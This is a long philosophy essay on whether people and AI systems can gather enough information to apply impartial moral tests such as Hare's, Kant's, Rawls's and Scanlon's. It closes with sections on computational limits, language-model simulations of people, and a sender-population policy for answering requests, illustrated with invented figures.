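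This method cannot show that anyone judges well, because a person may be consistently wrong. But the argument for rules needs only evidence that people judge badly, and they can get some of that evidence without an archangel. So Hare's reply seems to work for promises, lies and other things people do often.

It works less well for decisions that have few precedents. A legislator who is the first to abolish imprisonment for debt has no neighbouring county to look at. A case can also belong to more than one type. A promise may be made to a dying man or obtained by threats, and evidence about promises in general may be a poor guide to promises made under threat. Narrowing the type makes the evidence more relevant but leaves less of it, and eventually B is back to asking about A alone.

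Elstein thinks people's existing principles are probably fairly close to the best ones, since people came to hold them partly because they are useful. This gives a prole some reason to trust his upbringing. But creditors may also teach their children to despise debtors because it suits creditors. Hare warned against relying on what an audience already finds obvious, and remarked that it would not do to advocate liberal solutions in a book for publication in South Africa, then under apartheid.

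### When to depart from a principle

Hare said there is no philosophical answer to when one should think like an archangel. It depends on each person's powers of thought and character, and people who overestimate theirs may end up as fallen archangels.

When their principles conflict, agents sometimes need some of the information that the principles were supposed to save them from finding. Hare imagines that he has promised his children a picnic on the river when a lifelong friend arrives from Australia, with only that afternoon to see Oxford. His principles about promises and friends require him both to go on the picnic and to show his friend the colleges. To decide, he has to work out how disappointed his children and his friend would be, but he knows them well and can ask them.

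It is harder to know when to depart from a principle that does not conflict with any other. Elstein notes that we would do best to follow the principle in some cases and judge for ourselves in others, but that we cannot reliably tell which are which, because the weaknesses that spoil our judgement are often subtle. He concludes that we should be very confident before we override a principle.

This is good advice only if people are more often right when they feel more confident. In the experiments on couples by Eyal and colleagues, confidence was almost unrelated to accuracy. If the same is true of Ruth's moral judgements, waiting until she feels sure will make her break fewer promises, but the same proportion of her decisions to break one will be mistaken.

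She would do better with a check that does not depend on how sure she feels. Suppose that she breaks a promise only if two other people agree that she should, and that each of them is also right 80 percent of the time. If the three judge independently, they will all recognise a real exception with a probability of 0.8³ = 0.512, and will all mistake an ordinary promise for one with a probability of 0.2³ = 0.008. Her expected total is

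(10 × 5 × 0.512) − (90 × 10 × 0.008) = 25.6 − 7.2 = +18.4.

Ruth now does better than she would by always keeping her promises, although none of the three could do so alone. But this depends on their making different mistakes. Friends who have heard the story only from Ruth will probably be misled in the same way she is, so she should also let the person she made the promise to explain the matter to them.

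### Whether one mind can work at both levels

Ruth may decide in advance to keep her promises even when breaking them looks better. When the time comes, though, she will still believe that the right act is the one that does the most good, and breaking the promise will seem to be that act. If she always acts on that belief, her rule has no effect. Elstein therefore says that she has to internalize the rule, so that she cares about keeping promises and feels guilty when she breaks one.

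Hare agreed, and gave an example in which he smuggles a woman through the Berlin Wall in his luggage. He is certain that he ought to lie to the guards, but he still feels guilty about it and thinks he would be a worse man if he felt no guilt. He therefore disliked the phrase "rules of thumb", because engineers and gunners use such rules to save time and feel no guilt about breaking them.

Mackie (1984), in *Rights, utility, and universalization*, granted that a reasonable utilitarian would recommend fairly strict principles and firm dispositions in favour of things like honesty, keeping agreements and gratitude. Nagel likewise thought it much better for people to be overwhelmingly revolted by torture than to consider it case by case. But Mackie and Bernard Williams doubted that a person could hold such principles wholeheartedly while regarding them as means to good results.

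Williams argued that a disposition such as loyalty is also a way of seeing a situation. A loyal woman sees that her friend is in trouble and needs her. From the archangel's point of view, all that matters is how far everyone's preferences are satisfied, and her loyalty is a means to satisfying them. Williams thought she could not see the situation both ways at once, and would need "some kind of willed forgetting" to alternate between them.

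Hare answered that a military commander can think at the same time about the details of tactics, the overall aim of victory, and principles he has learned, such as concentrating his forces. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that this is true of rules of thumb, which the commander follows only while they help him win. He need not feel guilty about dividing his forces when that is the best way to win. The comparison therefore leaves out the guilt that Hare thought distinguished moral principles from rules of thumb.

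Hare gave a better example in his lecture, from the film *The Cruel Sea*. The commander of a warship can attack an enemy submarine only by dropping depth charges among survivors in the water. If he lets the submarine escape, it will sink more ships. He drops the charges and is in anguish, and Hare says that we would think worse of him if he were not. The commander does combine a judgement about what is best with a strong reluctance to kill the survivors. But he may never have thought of this reluctance as a useful product of his upbringing, and Williams asks what would happen to it if he did.

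Elstein replies that understanding why a virtue is useful need not destroy it. David Hume thought that respect for property was a human invention that served people's interests, but there is no reason to think he lacked that respect himself. Elstein admits that people may feel torn when they see that being virtuous will do no good on a particular occasion. He thinks people really are like this, so predicting it does not count against a theory.

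Ruth's promises support Hare up to a point. When she is tempted to break one, she can remember that of every 26 promises that look to her like exceptions to the rule, 18 are not. Thinking about why she has the rule then gives her a reason to doubt her present judgement and keep the promise, so she does not have to make herself forget anything. But if she knows for certain that breaking the promise would be better, she no longer has this reason. She has only a reluctance to break it, which, on Hare's theory, she would be right to overcome.

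Williams would say that this still misdescribes her. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on him, he thought people's commitments often give their lives meaning, so they cannot regard them merely as devices. In his best-known example, a man can save only one of two people, one of whom is his wife. If he saves her because she is his wife and because morality permits saving one's wife in such situations, he has had one thought too many. Hare could agree that the man should act without the second thought, since men who stop to consider the general effects of marital loyalty would probably make worse husbands. But he would still have to say that those effects ultimately justify the man's loyalty.

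Nagel found this kind of explanation implausible. If someone refuses to betray a friend who trusted her, her reason seems to come from the friend and their relationship, not from the general usefulness of being unwilling to betray people. Hare can answer that a good upbringing would make loyalty feel like this. But loyalty would feel the same if people owed it to their friends whether or not it was useful, so the feeling cannot show whether Nagel or Hare is right.

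## Impartial tests that need less information

Hare kept the archangel as his standard and gave ordinary people simpler rules to live by. Other philosophers have changed the test itself so that it needs fewer facts. A test that leaves out A's fear of prison is much easier for B to use. But its result is the same whether or not A is afraid, so that result may be wrong if the fear matters.

### Kant's test of maxims

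Immanuel Kant's test applies to a maxim, the principle on which a person acts. He held that people should act only on maxims that they can at the same time will as universal laws. This formula does not mention what anybody wants. Onora O'Neill contrasts it with Hare's test in *Consistency in action* (1990). She argues that if what is acceptable depends on what people want, any type of act could become acceptable through some change in human desires.

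B can therefore apply it without knowing A's feelings, though he needs some general knowledge. Kleingeld (2017) explains in *Contradiction and Kant's Formula of Universal Law* that O'Neill assumes people know roughly how vulnerable they are and what normally happens when someone acts on the maxim.

In Kant's best-known example, a man who needs money promises to repay a loan, knowing that he never will. His maxim is to borrow on a false promise whenever he is in need. To test it, he imagines a world in which everybody in need does this as if by a law of nature. Kant thought that nobody in that world would believe such a promise, so the man could not borrow money by making one. Christine Korsgaard takes the contradiction to be that the universal law would defeat the purpose of his lie. On Kleingeld's reading, he wills that he himself act on the maxim and also wills a law under which nobody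 could. Either way, he does not need to know how rich the lender is or how much she would mind losing the money.

Sesardić (2020), in *Kant Can't Get No . . . Contradiction*, doubts that promising would collapse. A sensible liar breaks his promises only when it suits him, and even a selfish borrower often gains by repaying. If one promise in five is false and lenders cannot tell which, a lender who makes 100 loans of £100 can break even by charging 25 percent interest, because 80 borrowers will repay £125 each, or £10,000 in all. The liar can therefore still get his loan. Sesardić adds that a lender who trusts nobody may still lend if she expects the courts to make borrowers pay.

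A defender of Kant could answer that a liar takes advantage of trust, and that lending backed by courts and high interest is no longer based on trust. But to know whether trust would disappear, we need to know something about how lenders behave. Kant's test therefore still involves an empirical question, although this one is much easier to answer than how A would feel in a cell.

The test also needs an accurate statement of the maxim. In *Acting on Principle*, O'Neill quotes Elizabeth Anscombe's complaint that Kant never considered that a lie might be relevantly described as anything but a lie. If the man's maxim is to lie to red-haired lenders on the first Tuesday in August, everyone could adopt it and most promises would still be believable. Banham (2012), in *O'Neill and Kant on Rational Willing*, explains O'Neill's answer that a maxim is the underlying principle that guides someone's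 more specific intentions. The colour of the lender's hair plays no part in why the man lies, so it doesn't belong in his maxim.

This seems right, but it means B needs to know more about himself. Banham notes that people may be unable to state their own maxims, which we have to infer from how their actions fit together. B may believe that he jails debtors to protect honest trade when he mostly wants to see A humiliated.

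Even if B states his maxim honestly, the test may miss what is wrong with it. Suppose his maxim is to have debtors jailed when they do not pay, in order to recover the money. Every creditor could do this, and debtors might well pay more promptly. Kant also rejected some maxims that could be universal laws but that nobody could consistently will as laws, such as never helping anyone. O'Neill's explanation is that human beings know they will sometimes need help. B may need mercy one day too, so he has a reason not to adopt a maxim of never showing any. But this doesn't tell him whether to show mercy to A, because he has left out how much A would suffer.

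Ring (1993), in *Towards an Adequate Theory of Universalizability*, defends Kant's test against Hare's but concedes that Kant's may not help with difficult dilemmas. O'Neill (1998), in *Fundamental principles*, says it remains controversial whether a strictly Kantian approach can establish any specific duties.

The test also leaves out what other people are actually doing. Perl, in *Some Question-Begging Objections to Rule Consequentialism*, reports Derek Parfit's objection that Kant's formula can require acts that make things go very badly because others are not acting the same way. A similar objection applies to the view that people should follow whichever rules would have the best results if everyone accepted them. A rule against all violence would have very good results if everyone accepted it, but someone who follows it while her neighbours are being attacked may leave them defenceless.

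### "What if everybody did that?"

People often ask "What if everyone did that?" about littering or not voting. The question resembles Kant's test, but people who ask it are usually thinking about results. *The logic of universalization guides moral judgment* (Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2020) tests whether this kind of reasoning affects moral judgements. Taken literally, the question would make it wrong to become a dentist, since society would collapse if everyone became one. The paper therefore proposes that people imagine what would happen if everyone *felt free* to do the act. Becoming a dentist passes this test because everyone already feels free to do it and few people want to.

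In their main story, twenty holidaymakers fish in a lake, and a new hook would let each of them catch many more fish. If fewer than three people use it, no harm results, but if more than seven do, the fish will be gone by the end of the summer. John wants to use the hook. In one version, none of the others is interested. In another, they would all like to use it but have decided not to because they worry about the fish. In both versions, John knows that nobody else will use the hook, so using it will do no damage.

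When nobody else was interested, 76 percent of participants thought John's act was acceptable, compared with 44 percent when everyone was. The researchers got similar results with stories about mushrooms, birds, rabbits and clams.

To check that participants were not simply copying the other fishermen's restraint, the researchers ran an experiment in which all the others were interested but preferred traditional methods. They varied whether the fish could run out. When the fish could run out, 51 percent of participants found John's act acceptable, compared with 93 percent when the fish could not.

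In another story, John owns a tour boat and wants to use a new engine oil. If too many people used it, the fish would die, but his business would not suffer. On Korsgaard's reading of Kant, there should be no contradiction, because John could still achieve his purpose if everyone used the oil. Yet about 71 percent of participants accepted his act when the fishermen were not interested in the oil, and only 42 percent did when they were. Participants seem to have considered what would happen to everyone who used the lake.

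The researchers described these judgements with a formula. If *n* people are interested, the probability that someone finds the act acceptable is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(τ(U(0) − U(n)) + β)).

U(n) is how well things go for the group if all *n* interested people act, and U(0) is how well they go if nobody does. τ measures how much the difference between them affects the judgement, and β measures a general tendency to permit or forbid. With the invented values τ = 0.05, β = −1 and U(0) = 0, the probability is about 78 percent if few people are interested and their using the hook would improve things slightly, so that U(n) = 5. It falls to about 27 percent if many are interested and the fish would disappear, so that U(n) = −40.

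To make the judgement, a participant needs to know only how many people are interested, how many the lake can support and roughly how bad it would be to lose the fish. She does not need to know who the fishermen are or what it is like to be any of them. But the test ignores what John knows the others will do, so it can forbid an act that would benefit him and harm nobody.

Most participants did not appear to reason this way. When the researchers varied the number of interested people within the same story, 55 percent always accepted John's act and 18 percent always rejected it. The other 27 percent changed their answers, mainly at the point where the fish would begin to suffer. The researchers had excluded half of the 700 people recruited for that experiment because they failed control questions.

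Children aged four to eleven showed a weaker version of the same pattern. In one story, a boy wants to take a stone from a path for his collection. Of the 180 children who judged two stories, 143 gave the same answer to both, 26 allowed the act only when nobody else was interested, and 11 allowed it only when others were interested.

The stories in the experiments supplied these facts, so the results do not show that people could find them for themselves. On a real lake, John would have to ask a biologist how many hooks the fish population could survive, and the biologist might not know. The researchers also leave open how people choose the rule to universalize, which could be that everybody may use the hook or that everybody named John may.

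A related abstract, *How do People Universalize?*, considers queue-jumping. Fully imagining a world in which nobody respects queues would require working out what each person would do when everyone is trying to anticipate everyone else. The paper therefore compares people's judgements with models that use shortcuts.

Perl raises a similar difficulty about moral rules. Suppose that one rule lets people sacrifice a stranger's toe without her consent to save a life, and another requires her consent. An economist might study how each rule would affect people's willingness to take risks, but most of us have no method for comparing the rules. Perl quotes John Stuart Mill's reply to such worries, that human beings have had their whole history to learn what actions tend to cause. This reply works well for lying and breaking promises, but it helps John less because the hook is new.

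### Hume's general point of view

David Hume described a test that also depends on knowledge of what actions and characters tend to cause. A man may feel more warmly towards his hard-working servant than towards Marcus Brutus, whom he knows only from history books, but he doesn't conclude that the servant is the better man. Hume thought that people correct for such differences by taking a general point of view. Geoffrey Sayre-McCord argued in 1994 that Hume meant this to be a standpoint nearly everyone could reach, unlike an ideal observer's.

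On Sayre-McCord's reading of Hume, as Kawall presents it, the judge sets aside her own connection with the person she is judging. She considers the "narrow circle" of people around him and responds with sympathy to how his character tends to affect them. She can ignore what his character causes on a particular occasion, and she does not need to trace its effects on everybody. Hume wrote that "virtue in rags is still virtue", and that we love a good man even in a dungeon, where he can help nobody.

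This standard works well for judging A, who may be honest and generous but unlucky in trade. It also lets us call B harsh if he regularly makes his clerks and debtors miserable. But it is less useful to B in deciding what to do. A kind man might occasionally have good reason to jail a debtor, and whether this is such an occasion may depend on the particular effects that the judge has set aside.

Ignoring people outside the narrow circle can also cause mistakes, since a slave trader may delight his family and clerks. A defender of Hume would say that the slaves belong in the circle, but then we need a way to decide who belongs, and Kawall asks whether that would take an ideal observer. He points out that Hume thought a politician's circle might include a whole nation, in which case judging her would be beyond normal human abilities.

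Kawall's main argument is a dilemma. If we judge people by the motives they appear to have, a clever hypocrite will fool us, and our judgements will be too prone to error to carry much authority. If we have to know their real motives, Hume's general point of view is hardly easier to reach than the ideal observer's. Kawall compares the difference to the one between running at 100 and 150 kilometres an hour. Reaching the general point of view would not end disagreement either, since two people who disagree may each believe they have reached it.

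The dilemma seems too severe. Someone who has lived with a man for twenty years can know his character well without being able to read his mind. She may still be wrong about him, but Kawall himself defends our knowledge of the ideal observer's reactions by saying that a reliable method need not be infallible. Hume's defenders can say the same about judging people we know well. Kawall's argument is stronger for politicians, whom most of us know only from a distance.

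### Rawls's veil of ignorance

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls imagined people choosing the basic principles of their society with some information deliberately withheld. Behind this "veil of ignorance", they know general facts about economics, politics and psychology, but not their own class, talents, religion or willingness to take risks.

The veil prevents a rich man from choosing principles that favour the rich. It also lets us consider only how one person would reason, because nobody behind it knows anything that distinguishes one chooser from another, so the same arguments will persuade all of them.

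Rawls also avoided comparing the strengths of people's preferences. His choosers compare shares of "primary goods", such as rights, opportunities and income, which are useful to people with very different aims. Rawls argued that because the choosers have no basis for estimating their chances of ending up in each position, they would protect themselves against the worst one rather than average over all of them, as in Harsanyi's rankings. A legislator who reasoned roughly like this about debt would need to know how badly the worst-off debtors would fare under each law, but not how many of them there would be.

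The veil and the list of primary goods leave out information that can matter a great deal. Amartya Sen objected in 1979 that people differ in what they can do with the same goods. If two people each have £20,000 a year, but one has to spend £6,000 of it on a wheelchair and adapted transport, she can do much less with the same income.

Rawls could answer that not every decision has to be made behind the full veil. In his sequence of stages, people learn more as they move from basic principles to a constitution and then to laws. By the time a judge applies a law to a particular person, she may know all the facts. This is a sensible way to design institutions, but B is deciding what to do about one man, so he is already at the judge's stage, where the veil has been lifted and he has to find the facts.

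### Benhabib's complaint

Seyla Benhabib thought the veil of ignorance made impartial judgement harder. In her 1987 essay *The Generalized and the Concrete Other*, she distinguished two ways of seeing another person: as a rational being with the same rights as everyone else, or as an individual with a particular history, needs and feelings. She argued that only the shared features remain behind the veil, so there is nobody different from oneself whose perspective one could take.

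She also concluded that people who want to treat like cases alike, as universalizability requires, must be able to tell which cases are alike, and that this depends on who the people in them are. Suppose two men each owe £50 to an old friend and are six months late in paying. One knows the money was a loan. The other believes his friend gave him the money in return for years of unpaid help. A judge who knows only the amounts and dates will treat the cases as the same.

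Defenders of Rawls can again say that such details belong to a later stage. But this does not fully answer Benhabib, because people who don't know how lives differ may choose bad principles before that stage begins. If nobody behind the veil thinks about who looks after small children, for example, their principles may ignore unpaid work at home.

Susan Moller Okin gave a better reply in *Justice, Gender, and the Family* (1989). Someone who doesn't know who she will turn out to be has to consider each position in turn, including those of people very unlike herself, rather than reason as though she were nobody in particular. On this view, she still knows behind the veil what kinds of people there are.

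I think Okin's reading is more useful, but it requires much of the work that the veil was supposed to save. The hospital official would have to learn how the closure looks to dialysis patients, night nurses and the parents of sick children. She could still group people, but she might put two of them in the same group only because she did not know how they differed.

### Scanlon's generic reasons

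T. M. Scanlon's test relies on this kind of knowledge about types of people. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), he held that an act is wrong if every set of principles permitting it is one that somebody could reasonably reject, assuming that everyone is looking for principles that others could also accept.

The objections that count rest on what Scanlon called generic reasons, which people have because of their situation, described in general terms. We usually cannot know which individuals a principle will affect, so we rely on common knowledge about what people in each position have reason to want. B knows that prisoners lose their freedom and their earnings, and that parents in prison cannot look after their children. Even if he has never met A, he can weigh these objections against a creditor's reasons for wanting his money.

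Scanlon did not measure the importance of an objection by the strength of a preference. In *Preference and Urgency* (1975), he imagined a man who would go without a decent diet to build a monument to his god. The man may want the monument more than food, but his claim to help with building it is weaker than his claim to help if he is starving. A judge can accept this without knowing how much he wants the monument.

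She also does not always have to add up everyone's interests. In another of Scanlon's examples, a worker called Jones is trapped in a television station and suffering painful electric shocks. To rescue him at once, his colleagues would have to interrupt the broadcast of a World Cup match for fifteen minutes. Scanlon thought they should do so however many people were watching, because each viewer's complaint is small compared with Jones's. His colleagues therefore do not have to count the viewers.

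Generic reasons can mislead when someone is unusual. B might conclude that debtors have no reasonable objection to one night in a cell, even though one night would terrify A. Scanlon can reply that generic reasons need not be reasons that most people have. We can describe A's position as that of a debtor who panics in locked rooms, and ask what anyone in that position could object to. But B will not think to do this unless he knows about A's panic, and he has to learn more about A to make the description fit A more closely.

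A principle could deal with this by requiring creditors to make enquiries before they jail anyone. Debtors have good reason to want such a principle, and a creditor can know this before making any enquiries.

It would not correct mistakes about what a whole group has reason to want. The able-bodied people in Oregon who said they would rather be dead than use a wheelchair presumably thought they were relying on common knowledge.

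### Letting people speak for themselves

Jürgen Habermas wanted the people affected to supply the information. According to the discourse ethics he developed in the 1980s, a norm is valid only if everyone affected could freely accept the effects it would be expected to have on each person's interests if people generally followed it. He argued against Rawls that a single thinker cannot settle this, and that people must actually discuss it, with everyone free to speak, question others and challenge their reasons.

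There is evidence that asking works better than imagining. In a discussion with A, B also does not have to guess which facts might matter, because A will bring up his daughter. Other people can correct A if he is mistaken about his own situation, for example by telling him that the rumour about beatings is false.

The participants still cannot foresee every case a norm will apply to. In 1988, Klaus Günther argued that they would need unlimited time and knowledge to justify a norm for all possible situations. He proposed that they justify it using what they know now, and discuss separately how it applies given the details of each case. Habermas adopted this division. A town could agree that creditors may jail debtors who refuse to pay, and A could still argue that the rule does not fit a man who cannot pay.

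Discussion takes a lot of time. If each of the 10,000 people affected by the ward's closure spoke for five minutes, the meeting would last 833 hours, or 104 eight-hour days. If everyone listened to everyone else, they would spend more than eight million hours in total, compared with the 25,000 hours the official would have needed to imagine all their positions. The town could choose representatives, but the representatives would have to know what the people they represented wanted.

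People may also withhold or distort what they know. A may be ashamed to say that he panics in locked rooms, or afraid to contradict a man he owes money to. If the strongest objection is likely to win, patients have a reason to exaggerate theirs. Habermas required participants to be sincere and free from pressure, but B cannot always tell whether A meets either condition.

Some of those affected cannot take part, including people not yet born, small children and unconscious patients. Habermas allowed others to speak on their behalf, but an advocate has to find out what these people would say, and they cannot correct him if he gets it wrong. A patient's daughter may tell the official that her father would want the ward to stay open. She probably knows him better than anyone else in the room, but she may also want it open because she lives nearby and could keep visiting him every day.

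## AI systems that apply impartial tests

An AI system could do much of the work that the people in these examples could not. The hospital official had 150,000 positions to consider. At ten seconds per position, a thousand copies of a language model (a program that learns to produce text from vast amounts of it) running at once would finish in 25 minutes. The copies could also talk to all 10,000 people affected in one evening, whereas a public meeting would take 104 days.

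This weakens but doesn't refute the information objection's second premise, that no finite agent achieves full representation. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses Cherniak's phrase "finitary predicament" to describe how every agent with a physical body has limited memory and speed and can only be in certain places. A computer is in this predicament too. It can read every letter A has written, but if A is ashamed of panicking in locked rooms, A won't have mentioned it in any of them.

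B knows who A is, but a machine often lacks this information about the people it deals with. A model that answers messages usually receives only the text and cannot check whether the sender is a nurse, a child or a liar. It has to guess who a person is before it can represent that person's situation fully.

An AI system may also lack the relevant experiences. Nobody knows whether present language models feel anything. If they don't, a model cannot know what A's fear is like in the sense that Hare required, though it might still learn how strong the fear is. Hare's argument also moves B by getting him to care what would happen to him in A's place, which would not work on a machine that did not care what happened to it. Its designers would have to train it to give weight to other people's preferences directly.

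Premise 3 also looks different for AI systems. People grow up with methods for making decisions and can argue later about what makes acts right, but the designers of an AI system have to choose its decision method, and they need a standard for judging that method.

### More plans than a computer can compare

In *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* (2023), Jakob Stenseke, a philosopher at Lund University, studies how quickly moral problems become too hard for a computer to solve. In one part of the analysis, he gives an imaginary machine an oracle that instantly returns the value of any plan's outcome. The machine therefore has all the facts and a common scale for comparing plans, and only has to find the best one.

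If the AI system can do only one of n possible acts, the task is easy because it asks the oracle only n questions. If it can do up to two, it asks n(n + 1)/2 questions, or n² if the order of the acts matters. But if a plan can contain any number of acts, and each act can change the effects of the others, there are 2ⁿ − 1 plans to ask about.

Suppose the official has 20 measures available, such as running a shuttle bus, hiring two nurses or moving the dialysis machines. She can combine them in 1,048,575 ways. A computer that compares a billion plans a second could check them all in about a thousandth of a second, but with 60 measures it would need about 37 years. (Stenseke gives 37 billion years for the same calculation with 60 salad bar ingredients, which would be right for one salad a second.) If the order of the measures matters, even 20 would take about 210 years. Faster machines don't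 help much, because every extra measure at least doubles the work. Even if order didn't matter, a computer a thousand times as fast could handle only about ten more measures in the same time.

Stenseke concludes that perfect moral machines are impossible. His argument supports the practical version of the information objection even for a judge who has all the facts the test requires. An archangel therefore needs extraordinary speed as well as knowledge. But the result concerns machines that must find the best plan in every case, including the hardest ones. B has only a few options, and if the official's 60 measures did not affect one another, the machine would need only 60 questions, one for each measure.

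A universalizability test also starts from a judgement that somebody has already made. If the judgement is that closing the ward is better than keeping it open, the AI system has to evaluate two plans. It may have to evaluate every possible plan only if the judgement is that no other plan would be better.

A machine that cannot find the best plan can look for a good one. For some problems, there are fast approximation methods guaranteed to come within a certain distance of the best answer. Stenseke concentrates on exact answers partly because someone would have to justify accepting that gap, which may be large. In one of his examples, the best solution has a moral value of 100 and the best approximation 50.

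Other shortcuts come with no guarantee. Suppose the official could open a clinic in the next town, which would lose 5 points because patients cannot get there, or run a bus there, which would lose 5 points because there is no clinic. Doing both would gain 60 points. A machine that saves time by considering each measure separately will reject both.

### Predicting particular people

A real system has to predict how everyone will fare, whereas the oracle in Stenseke's example already knows. Several research groups have tested how well language models predict what particular people will say and do.

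In *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) had an AI interviewer talk to 1,052 Americans for two hours each about their lives and opinions. They then gave a language model one person's transcript at a time and told it to answer questions as that person would. The questions included 177 from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes and behaviour.

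The model chose the same answer as the real person 69 percent of the time, compared with 27 percent for random guessing. When the participants retook the survey two weeks later, they repeated 81 percent of their own answers. The researchers divide 69 by 81 and report that the simulations were 85 percent as accurate as the people themselves. When the model had only a person's age, gender, race and political ideology, the ratio was 71 percent.

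The interviews helped less in predicting what people did when money was at stake. In games where participants could share money, trust a stranger or cooperate, the simulations based on interviews did not make significantly smaller errors than those based on age, gender, race and ideology.

Park and colleagues separately tested whether the simulations could predict averages, by having the participants and their simulations take part in five psychology experiments. The same four experiments produced the expected effect in both groups. Effects that were larger in the people also tended to be larger in the simulations, with a correlation of 0.98. However, five experiments are very few, and the simulations can badly misjudge the size of an effect despite the high correlation. In one experiment the effect was 0.33 standard deviations among the people and 2.97 among their simulations, nine times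 as large. An official who used the simulations to compare losses with gains could therefore get the direction of each effect right and still reach the wrong decision.

A later test, a 2025 mega-study by Tianyi Peng, Olivier Toubia and colleagues, gave less encouraging results for individuals. It compared people with "digital twins", which are simulations based on detailed records of their earlier answers. Across 19 studies and 164 outcomes, the correlation between a person's answers and the simulation's averaged only about 0.2. The detailed records made it easier to predict how people differed from each other, but did little to improve predictions of exact answers or of averages. This correlation is not directly comparable with the earlier result, which was a share of matching answers, and the studies asked about different things. But a good score on a general survey of attitudes clearly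 does not guarantee a good prediction of how someone will respond to something new, such as the closure of their hospital ward.

Good simulations also take a lot of other people's time. Two-hour interviews with all 10,000 people would take 20,000 hours, nearly as long as the official would have needed to imagine all their positions herself. Park and colleagues found that the simulations lost only some of their accuracy when they removed 80 percent of each transcript, so 24 minutes a person might be enough. But anybody who has 24 minutes with a dialysis patient could ask him about the ward directly. Simulation is more useful for questions that come up later, or for people who can no longer answer. The patient then cannot correct the simulation, just as he cannot correct his daughter when she speaks on his behalf.

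### Artificial advisers and extrapolated wishes

Alberto Giubilini and Julian Savulescu proposed an artificial moral adviser in 2018. They modelled it on Firth's ideal observer, but made its advice depend on the user's own values, within certain limits. The user tells the system which principles he holds. It gathers the facts, applies his principles without fatigue or favouritism, and advises him accordingly.

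If B tells the adviser that he would never leave a child with no one to look after her, it can check whether A has children, the fact B was most likely to miss, before he thinks to ask. It could also detect that last year B let off a richer debtor who gave the same excuse. But the adviser applies B's principles, not A's. If those principles give little weight to a debtor's feelings, a consistent adviser will too, unless its designers have set limits that prevent this. Giubilini and Savulescu's system needs much less information than Hare's test, partly because it does not have to take on everybody's preferences.

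In 2004, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky had suggested something far more ambitious. He proposed that a machine much more intelligent than any human should pursue humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition", which is roughly what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more the people they wished they were, and had grown up further together. The machine would act only where people's extrapolated wishes agreed.

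Yudkowsky explained the idea with two boxes. Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he believes the diamond is there, but it is in box B. If Fred knew this he would want box B, so a machine that serves his extrapolated wishes gives him box B. This case is as straightforward as that of Lonnie and the milk, but when the wishes concern how to live, the proposal has the same problems as full-information accounts, including Rosati's and Sobel's doubts about an adviser who has lived every life. The LessWrong post by crazy88 and a co-author discusses Sobel's arguments because they could undermine a single-person version of Yudkowsky's idea.

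Yudkowsky anticipated part of this. He wanted the machine to estimate how uncertain its predictions were, and how far the extrapolated person had moved from anyone the actual person would recognise. He also thought it should take less agreement to stop the machine from acting than to make it act. These precautions are sensible, and they resemble the view that a verdict exists only where further information would no longer change it. They also mean that the machine may give little guidance on hard cases. If fully informed people would still disagree about whether small gains to thousands can outweigh ten deaths, the machine has no shared wish to follow when the official asks it about the ward.

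The proposal also leaves premise 2 largely intact. Nobody can work out what billions of people would want after growing up further together, so Yudkowsky proposed leaving that work to a machine that did not yet exist. People would have to trust the machine's answers without being able to check them, just as B cannot check what an ideal observer thinks of him.

### How much effort a decision deserves

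An AI system with limited time to act needs a way to decide how much to deliberate. Sydney Levine, who led the 2020 experiments on fishing hooks, is also the first author of *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (2025). The paper starts from contractualism, the view that the right principles are those the affected parties would agree on through a fair process. Requiring such agreement is meant to prevent one party from imposing its values on everyone else. Getting thousands of people to agree is slow and expensive, so the paper proposes that AI systems use approximations and weigh the accuracy of each against the resources it takes.

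Following a familiar rule is the approximation that takes the least effort. Working out the bargain that the parties would probably strike takes more effort, and bringing them together to negotiate takes even more.

Suppose that a rule gives the result people would agree on in 90 percent of cases and costs nothing to apply, while consulting everyone gives it in 99 percent of cases and costs 2 points. If a mistake does L points of harm, the expected loss is 0.10L with the rule and 2 + 0.01L with the consultation. The two are equal when

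L = 2 / 0.09, or about 22 points.

A robot deciding where to leave a parcel should follow the rule. A system that advises on whether to jail A should consult people.

This improves on Ruth's policy of always keeping her promises, because the amount of thought can vary with the case. But the system has to estimate L before it investigates, and only the more thorough method may reveal the fact that makes a mistake serious. For example, one night in a cell seems minor to anyone who doesn't know about A's panic.

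The system could handle some of these cases by estimating the stakes from the type of decision, as Hare's drivers do when they put on seat belts. Locking somebody up can do serious harm, so the system should ask questions first even if this debtor seems cheerful. It will still miss cases where an ordinary-looking request matters enormously to someone.

### One answer for everyone who might have asked

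In January 2026, Anthropic published a constitution for its language model Claude, which describes the values and conduct it hopes the model will have. The document recommends the golden rule, the veil of ignorance and asking what principles one would want other agents in one's situation to follow. It treats these as helpful ideals and makes none of them the final test of an act.

It gives more practical advice about senders whom Claude cannot identify. Claude should imagine everyone who might plausibly send a given message in that context, and ask which way of responding would be best overall. The following invented numbers show how this works.

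Suppose 1,000 people ask how to open a common type of door lock without the key. Of these, 970 are locked out or curious, and a full answer is worth 2 points to each of them on average. The other 30 want to burgle a house. Most of them could find the instructions elsewhere, but the answer leads to two burglaries that would not otherwise have happened, each doing 300 points of harm. Claude could instead recommend a locksmith, which is worth half a point to each honest person and helps no burglars.

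| Response to all 1,000 | Gain to honest senders | Harm from burglaries | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full answer | 1,940 | 600 | +1,340 |
| Recommend a locksmith | 485 | 0 | +485 |
| Refuse | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The full answer is best with these figures, and would remain so until burglars made up about 7 percent of senders, so Claude does not need to know their exact share. If the message adds that the owners are on holiday until Sunday, the share of burglars is probably much higher, and Claude should not explain how to open the lock.

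The constitution allows for cases in which Claude should refuse a request even if only a tiny proportion of the people sending it would cause harm. Suppose a million people ask for help making a dangerous virus more contagious. If 999,999 are students who would each gain 2 points of benefit, and one would cause 50 million points of harm, Claude should refuse them all.

Universalizability does not require Claude to give everybody the same answer. A tenant locked out of her flat and a burglar are in very different situations, and anyone with full information would help only the tenant. Claude treats them alike only because their messages look the same. Similarly, Jill gives the mild drug although she knows it is not the best one. Claude can be confident that its policy is the best available and also that it will be wrong for some of the people who ask.

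To be impartial, the model also has to imagine people other than the senders, because the people who lose most may never send a message. A model that considered only the senders would leave out the householders, who appear in the table only because I added the burglaries.

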